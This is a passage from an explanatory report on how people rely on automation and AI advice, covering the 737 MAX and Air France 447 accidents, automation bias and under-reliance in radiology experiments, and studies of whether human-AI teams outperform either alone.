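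The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing expected that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back, correct it with the trim switches and, if it persisted, cut power to the trim motor. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In the accidents, the fault also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column, so the pilots had to work out which of several problems was real.

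Indonesia's accident investigators similarly concluded that the assumptions about pilots in the Lion Air case followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew couldn't have identified it by name. The assumptions did have some basis, because a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely.

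The Ethiopian crew had instructions that Boeing and the US regulator had sent out after the first crash. They also cut power to the electric trim, but the engines were still at take-off thrust and the plane was flying so fast that the manual trim wheel was extremely hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The American board later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their handling of the thrust. Even if that complaint is fair, a designer who counts on a pilot's response as a safeguard has to check that an ordinary crew can make it when other things are going wrong too.

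### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the general problem long before these accidents. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mostly about process plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they can't automate everything. They leave people to monitor the system and to take over when it fails.
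2. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens.
3. To take over, a person needs practised skills and a current picture of the process, and she gets both from doing the work that the machine now does.
4. The situations that defeat the automation tend to be the hard ones.

So the better the automation gets, the less prepared the person is for the moments when she is still needed. Bainbridge adds that if a computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person, or uses more information, the person can't properly check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

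Air France 447 fits this closely. The computers handed over without warning, in conditions they couldn't handle, to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that height. (The decline of such skills is a subject of its own.)

Strasbourg fits much less well. The autopilot probably did exactly what the captain had told it to do, and the crew were too busy rather than bored, so the second premise doesn't help explain the crash. It doesn't help explain the 737 MAX crashes either, because the pilots were already in control and MCAS was a background system that had never taken over any of their tasks. The first premise explains more, since Boeing relied on the crew to deal with whatever the software got wrong.

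The Strasbourg investigation isn't a fully independent test of the theory. The investigators listed Bainbridge and Woods among the researchers whose work they had used to interpret the crew's behaviour, so we should expect their account to resemble the theory.

### The case for automation

Accidents are a biased sample, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a crew that lost track of a mode and nothing about the thousands of flights on which the autopilot held its course while the pilots were tired. Barnett and Reiser (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, put the risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall of more than 97%. Automation spread through airline cockpits during those decades, but engines, training, radar and accident investigation also improved, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.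 The fall still counts against the view that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

Some automation protects crews against the mistakes described here. A ground proximity warning system, for example, sounds an alarm when a plane is descending towards terrain, but Air Inter had not fitted one to the Strasbourg aircraft. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people badly prepared for the failures that remain, which can become harder to handle even as they become much rarer.

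Airlines also changed how crews work by adopting crew resource management, which grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979. It teaches pilots to share what they know, divide the work and challenge each other. A co-pilot learns to ask a question, then state the problem plainly, and finally take control if nothing else works. Captains learn to invite questions and challenges. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost its hydraulic controls over Iowa, and its four pilots worked out together how to steer with the engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and the captain gave much of the credit to this training.

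How much this training helps in general is less clear. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies. Pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as intended, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents are now so rare that an airline could train all its crews and never see a measurable change in its accident rate.

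The cases suggest its limits. At Strasbourg, the co-pilot did challenge the captain. He corrected a wrong altimeter setting and was right about the turn. But nobody challenged the descent, because a pilot can only question a reading he has looked at himself. The more routine part of the method could have helped. Air Inter's procedures required pilots to announce each mode change, but the crew mostly didn't. On Air France 447, the pilot not flying gave the right instruction early on but didn't make sure his colleague had carried it out.

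### What carries over to machine learning

An autopilot has a finite set of documented modes, so a pilot who reads the mode label and knows the manual can work out what the aircraft will do. A machine-learning model has no such label for its mistakes, and it may do well on one kind of case and badly on another without any visible change. Many AI products also have ordinary modes, such as whether a chatbot may search the web or an agent may act without asking. These can cause mode errors, and designers can use what aviation learned about making it obvious which mode is active.

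The finding about miscalibrated knowledge probably applies to AI systems as well, because their users also spend most of their time on tasks that go well. Those users often face less time pressure than pilots. Someone reviewing a summary can stop and read the original, but the crew over Strasbourg could not pause to check. Errors can last longer, however, because a wrong interpretation may stay in a file for years, while a plane on the wrong path soon crashes. Most workplaces that adopt AI also have nothing comparable to aviation's flight recorders, regular pilot tests, and published investigations.

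The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper of March 2024 sorts machine learning applications by how they share work with people. At level 1 the system assists a person. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", which the agency divides into cooperation and collaboration. A cooperating system carries out the tasks assigned to it and reports back. A collaborating system must also share situation awareness with the person and be able to adjust the plan and the division of work as things change. In November 2025 the agency released its first proposed regulatory text on trustworthy AI for comment.

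On those definitions, the A320's autopilot only cooperated. A collaborative system might have prompted the captain to confirm that he intended to descend at 3,300 feet a minute on an approach, which would have been very useful at Strasbourg. But pilots will soon learn to dismiss such prompts if they often appear when nothing is wrong, so a learned model would have to predict accurately when one is needed.

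Another possibility is to help pilots before there is anything to approve. In an experiment with 32 professional pilots, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared a system that recommended a diversion airport with one that helped pilots keep track of their options throughout the flight. The continuous help encouraged pilots to think beyond what the system had taken into account, though recommendations could interrupt that thinking. Pilots decided faster when they had both continuous help and recommendations. A pilot who has been following the weather at three airports already knows something about the alternatives if the recommended one closes.

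## Relying on AI advice too much or too little: evidence from medicine

Like a pilot who receives a recommendation, a radiologist whose software marks a shadow on an X-ray has to decide how much weight to give the advice. Doctors can err by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. Many experiments on this come from radiology, where researchers can show many doctors the same image and compare their answers.

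### The terms, with one reader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't point it out. A radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas can make either error. She commits an error of commission if she calls a patient back for tests because the software marked a harmless patch, although older images on the next screen show that the patch hasn't changed in years. She commits an error of omission if the software marks nothing and she misses a tumour she would have found on her own.

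Complacency means checking too little because one assumes the machine is working properly. For example, the radiologist may only glance at the images without marks. Even if those images are all normal and she makes no mistake, she has been complacent. Under-reliance means failing to use good advice, such as dismissing a mark on a real tumour because the last ten marks were false alarms. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the mark on the tumour and dismissing the one on the harmless patch.

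Much of the early research was in aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues sent professional pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but the pilots shut it down anyway, and some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simpler flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it didn't flag and followed recommendations that contradicted fully reliable instruments.

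Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Attention here means more than looking, since some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study looked at the spot where the glideslope indicator had been and took minutes to notice that it was gone.

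### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy alone can't tell us whether someone relies on advice too much or too little. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two measures, and both require people to record an answer before they see the advice. One is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong accepts correct advice. The other is the share in which a person who was right rejects wrong advice. Here is an invented radiologist who reads 200 X-rays, writes down an answer for each, sees the software's answer, and then decides:

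| Her first answer | The software's answer | Cases | Her final answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

She accepted correct advice in 24 of the 40 cases where she needed it (60%) and rejected wrong advice in 12 of the 20 cases where she had been right (also 60%). She therefore relied on the software both too little and too much, keeping 16 errors it could have corrected and making 8 new ones by following it.

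Her accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the software alone was right in 170 cases, or 85%. A colleague who copied every answer without looking at an X-ray would have been more accurate than she was, scoring 100% for accepting correct advice and zero for rejecting wrong advice. Ignoring the software would have reversed those two scores.

The measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which may change how they treat it. Some designers ask for the early answer to produce that change. The results may therefore not apply to readers who see the image and the advice together.

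### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard label for findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and readers could also switch on a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

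| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, experience helped mammogram readers, but those with more than a decade of practice still got over half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. They gave the system's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own ratings a two.

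All three groups also under-relied on the AI, choosing a different category about one time in five when its suggestion was right. Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, perhaps because a doctor who overrules a machine looks independent even if she is mistaken.

These percentages are not rates for a real clinic. No AI system produced the suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate may not make the results look worse in every respect, because a reader who sees an error every few images has more chances to become suspicious than a reader who sees one a month.

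A bigger problem is that Dratsch and colleagues didn't have the radiologists read without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the radiologists would have given anyway, and we can't calculate either reliance measure.

A later study of breast screening did include unaided reading. According to Sánchez, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their gaze was also shorter in these cases. These were errors of omission, and the shorter gaze fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

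The same readers coped well with false alarms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). That seems to conflict with Dratsch and colleagues' results, but the advice took a different form. A reader can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but to check a suggested category she has to redo much of the reading. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

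### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

In a much larger experiment, radiologists on average gave the AI's predictions too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists used a slider to rate how likely each condition was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They always had the X-ray, and sometimes also had the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI system, or both.

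The system was CheXpert, an algorithm published in 2019 that uses only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the standard for judging everyone's answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion. By that standard, CheXpert was better than 78% of the participating radiologists at ranking patients who had a condition above those who didn't. When participants saw CheXpert's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate.

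The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when they had been unsure. They did worse when the AI gave a middling probability, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used data from radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They compared each estimate with what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the same information. They describe how people combine evidence with this equation:

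log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before advice)

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. Evidence from separate sources can be added when the odds are expressed as logarithms. A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own judgement (d) a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 but the AI's evidence only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and use "automation bias" only for the opposite case, in which b is larger than d.

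The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and then the AI gives a probability of 30%.

If she treats that prediction as separate evidence, it counts in favour of the condition, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would move from 50% to about 59%. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI analysed the same shadow and gave a lower figure, so she should probably lower her estimate, say to 40%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the actual radiologists similarly raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner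 would have lowered them.

In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from the mistake about independence. A radiologist who made that mistake but gave the AI's evidence its full weight would have gone up to 79%. A hospital that saw the figure of 0.26 and told its radiologists to trust the software more could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse.

The radiologists revised their estimates downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists might only revise upwards because they could face a lawsuit for ruling something out. A newer model would probably make better predictions than CheXpert, but if it uses the same image as the radiologist, she will still have to allow for the overlap between its information and hers.

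Radiologists readily followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment but gave the AI too little weight in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. These results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues' most striking figures come from cases in which the suggestion was wrong, where any weight is too much. Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight across all cases, where a system that is usually informative deserves a good deal. The same person can give an adviser too little weight in general and still make mistakes by following its wrong suggestions.

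The readers and the advice also differed. Dratsch and colleagues' readers, many of them beginners, saw a single category, while those in the other study were working radiologists who saw probabilities after studying 50 examples of the AI's output. Behaviour varied even among these radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but people with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

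### Physicians who stayed with a wrong label

Radiologists in these experiments had to judge each image as it came. Doctors might do better if they could see what happened to their patients and learn that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online, who decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

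The patients' labels had no bearing on their chances of recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

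| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the high-sensitivity label and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable or had a better opinion of AI in general were not significantly more influenced by the labels.

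Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the high-sensitivity label, so only three showed what happened without the drug. The participant would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in that group and 12 in the other. The recovery rates were the same, but anyone who counted successes would have concluded that the label was right. Doctors who withdraw life support from very premature infants because they expect the infants to die face a more extreme version of this problem.

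Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease and no reason to think that the system was untested. The samples were also small. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, equal recovery rates could easily occur by chance even if the drug worked 20 percentage points better in one group. A physician who assumed that the labels came from a large study could reasonably have still trusted them to some extent.

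The ratings in the second experiment are much harder to defend. Since 70% of untreated patients recovered, even a perfect drug could have raised recovery by only 30 points. The physicians may have understood the question differently and reported how often people got better after taking the drug. Their average ratings for patients with the high-sensitivity label, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. That would still be a mistake about cause and effect, but it would have little to do with AI.

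Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels from a human expert or a group that saw no labels. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. In such cases, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for a general tendency to follow advice from any source that seems knowledgeable.

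Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received language model suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues who received the unaltered suggestions. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

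### Questioning the advice or surrendering to it

In experiments, researchers usually decide what advice people see and when. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, instead watched how radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital used AI tools in their daily work. The tools helped them look for breast and lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own views and came without an explanation, so the radiologists ended up less certain than before.

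Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly investigated these differences. They tried to work out how the AI's finding related to what they knew, and sometimes changed their minds as a result. The radiologists in the other two departments also nominally had AI assistance, but they mostly set its results aside.

The lung radiologists were the only ones who regularly gave the AI a chance to improve their decisions, but that doesn't show they were the better users. The fieldwork couldn't establish who was right about each patient, and ignoring a tool is appropriate if it has little to add. The fieldwork does show how easily a hospital could mistake under-reliance for careful oversight, because a radiologist who never looks into the AI's result and one who examines it and disagrees will both produce the same signed report.

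Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call the other extreme cognitive surrender. The Straits Times quotes a definition in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Shaw and Nave's paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), reports experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first.

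Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People with the chatbot did better than people without it when its answers were right, and worse when its answers were wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when its answers had misled them.

These participants weren't doctors, and they were solving puzzles rather than assessing patients. But the puzzles are in one way better evidence of over-reliance than the mammograms, because anyone can check in a few seconds that a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20, while a beginner who doubts a BI-RADS category may have no quick way to check it. The word "surrender" suggests that people stopped thinking, which their answers alone can't establish. Somebody who has found chatbots reliable may deliberately accept their answers to save effort, and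 will make the same mistakes.

### When following advice is reasonable

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Under this definition, whether a decision was appropriate depends on how it turns out, but the person deciding doesn't yet know which advice is wrong. If an adviser is more accurate than she is on similar cases, and she has no sign that this case is an exception, she should follow the advice. She will sometimes be wrong, but less often than if she had relied on her own judgment.

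By that standard, some of the behaviour in these experiments looks sensible. Most of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists would have agreed more closely with the experts if they had copied the AI. An inexperienced reader in the mammography experiment had five months of practice and had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Someone who began by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely would then put the chance that the next suggestion was correct at 11 in 12. It is hard to call her biased for deferring to the AI, at least until she had some reason to notice its errors.

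A radiologist who reads every unmarked image as thoroughly as she would without the software will catch more of its mistakes, but she may have time for fewer patients. The fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study applies only to cancers the AI missed. To judge whether the readers relied on the AI too much, one would also have to count the cancers it helped them find. Large screening trials have found more cancers with AI support.

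An experiment that claims to show bias therefore needs to establish what participants would have decided alone and how accurate they had reason to think the system was. It also needs to give them some evidence, which they could check with reasonable effort, that the particular advice is wrong. The false engine fire meets this last condition well because the pilots had other instruments in front of them. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment lacks readings made without the AI's advice. If the claim is that people trust machines in particular, some participants also need to receive the same advice from a person.

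Agarwal and colleagues come closest to separating bias from reasonable deference. Someone who combines evidence correctly should not, on average, become less accurate when she gets an extra prediction, because she can ignore it. The radiologists in their study became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, so at least some of them must have used its predictions badly.

Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a false idea of how the AI worked. The radiologists had all learned in training that the AI used only the X-ray, but few people would work out from this how much its prediction overlapped with their own. If they misjudged the overlap, a display that compares the AI's reading with the radiologist's might help. If they understood it and still miscalculated, software that combines the two estimates for them would probably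 help more.

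## Complementarity: when a person and an AI system together beat either alone

A hospital that gives its radiologists AI software can judge the result by either of two standards. Augmentation means the radiologist and the software together do better than the radiologist alone. Synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, means they also do better than the software alone. The invented radiologist in the previous section achieved only augmentation, because she improved with the software but still scored below the software alone.

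Augmentation is sometimes the right standard. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital can't use the software alone, so it only needs to know whether the software helps the doctor. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually mean synergy. Without synergy, one could just use whichever of the two is better alone.

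### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The doctor alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the AI alone gets 85. Both are wrong in five cases, so someone who always chose the better of their two answers would get 95 right.

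The pair's score depends on the 25 cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 15 of these, or 60%, so a pair that always sided with it would score 85. The pair has to pick the right party in more than 60% of the disagreements to beat the AI, but in only more than 40% to beat the doctor. A pair that tossed a coin for every disagreement would average 82.5, which counts as augmentation because it beats the doctor alone. An experiment that only compares doctors with and without AI could therefore report success even if the pair chose no better than a coin toss.

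The pair's score also equals the AI's 85 plus the doctor's correct overrides minus her mistaken ones. If she overrules the AI eight times and is right five times, the pair scores 87. If she overrules it in all 25 disagreements, she is right in 10 and wrong in 15, so the pair scores 80, the same as she does alone.

In the example, all mistakes are equally bad, although missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The final answer is also always one of the two initial answers, whereas with open-ended questions, a doctor and a chatbot might arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

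### Why no simple rule is safe

A hospital might want a fixed rule for settling disagreements, such as following whichever party is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities for a case into a yes or a no. They prove that any such rule will do worse than even the less accurate party on some set of cases, unless it always follows the same party except when another party is completely certain. The proof assumes that each party's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that exactly 90% of the cases to which a party gives 90% turn out to be positive.

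An invented set of 100 X-rays illustrates the problem. A radiologist and a program each estimate the chance of a fracture:

| Radiologist | Program | X-rays | With a fracture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 12 | 4 |

The radiologist gives 80 X-rays a 90% chance of showing a fracture, and 72 of them do. She gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and 4 of them do. The program also gives 80 X-rays a 90% chance and 20 a 20% chance, but not always the same ones. Both are calibrated, and either alone would be right 88 times. They disagree on 16 X-rays, none of which shows a fracture. If the hospital follows whichever is more confident, it will go with the 90% each time, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. It will then be wrong on all 16 and right on 80 of the 100 overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55%,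 which is still above 50% and leads to the same mistakes.

The radiologist's 90% is reliable across all her cases, but not across those where the program disagrees with her. A hospital with records of past disagreements could notice this, use the lower figure, and score 96. It couldn't work this out from the probabilities alone, and the pattern might be reversed at another hospital.

The exception for certainty exists because a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. A probability of 95% isn't enough for the guarantee. People sometimes feel certain when they are wrong, so in practice even this arrangement needs checking.

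Combining judgments can improve accuracy when the parties' errors are independent. The majority vote of a large group of independent voters, each right more often than wrong, will be more accurate than any one of them. But when a radiologist and a program examine the same X-ray, their errors may not be independent. Together they can still do better than either alone if someone uses data to learn which of them tends to be right in which kinds of disagreement.

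The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that a particular rule will fail in a particular hospital. It also covers only rules based on the probabilities alone, whereas a doctor can examine the patient.

### When overruling the AI pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, let the final decision depend on anything about the case. In the simplest version of their framework, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and any answer the person and the AI share is final. The pair then achieves synergy if and only if it meets two conditions. The person must be right more often than wrong in the cases where the final decision sides with the person against the AI, and the AI must be right more often than wrong in the cases where the decision sides with the AI. If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, the condition about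 the person is enough.

This is the calculation from the worked example in general form. It is hard to dispute because it doesn't require calibrated probabilities or independent errors. It can't show a doctor which answers to overrule, but it does show that a hospital should count how often people are right and how often they are wrong when they overrule the AI.

Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. "Overrides" in this table are cases in which they kept their own answer against the AI's:

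| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
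| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Only the last three achieved synergy, and these were also the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements (440 of 507 on the knee scans), and were wrong more often than right when they did. They would have scored higher if they had accepted all the AI's answers. Campagner and colleagues call these four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the clinicians were willing to overrule the AI.

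Researchers simulated the AI system in five of the seven, including all four without synergy. The spinal X-ray result, by far the largest gain, is based on fewer than 300 readings.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy by combining the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They produced 370 effects because many tested several conditions.

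They report each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. This lets them compare, say, a test of accuracy with a rating of quality. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative figure means the pair did worse.

| The pair compared with | g | 95% interval |
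| --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

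On average, the experiments found augmentation without synergy. The lower four rows show how the results varied. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, so their small gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

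Whether combining a person and an AI system helped depended most on which was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tests that used the same design and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

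The arithmetic of the worked example gives this some support. It assumes that the person's errors and the AI's were independent, because the average scores can't be used to work out how far they overlapped. On that assumption, people judging hotel reviews had to pick the right party in about 69% of disagreements to beat the AI, and managed about 60%. For the birds, they needed 61% and managed 86%. The required rate was somewhat higher for hotel reviews, but people also chose much less well.

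These averages cover only what researchers chose to test. They leave out tasks that a person or an AI system can do only with the other's help, because that party's performance alone can't be measured. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each party beforehand. They showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts.

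### The same question with generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, and Malone and Michelle Vaccaro hoped for more from generative systems, because people can go back and forth with them over a draft. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. Its AI agents search for studies, decide which to include and extract the numbers, and they repeat this on a schedule to keep the results up to date. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

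People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). So generative AI has not, on average, closed the gap. Although −0.35 looks worse than the earlier −0.23, the intervals overlap and the studies differ, so we can't conclude that the gap has widened. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the gap from −0.35 to −0.20.

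In 2024 there were too few experiments to judge whether dividing the work helped, but in the new analysis the pairs that divided it did better by both standards. AI explanations were also associated with greater augmentation, which they had not been before. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the chance that a few would look important by luck, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

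Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, include results for the AI alone. The other experiments, nearly 400 of them, are little help in measuring synergy because they didn't test the AI without the person. The automation could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions it reviewed about which papers to include. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are older than those people use now.

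### Would people do better if they could learn?

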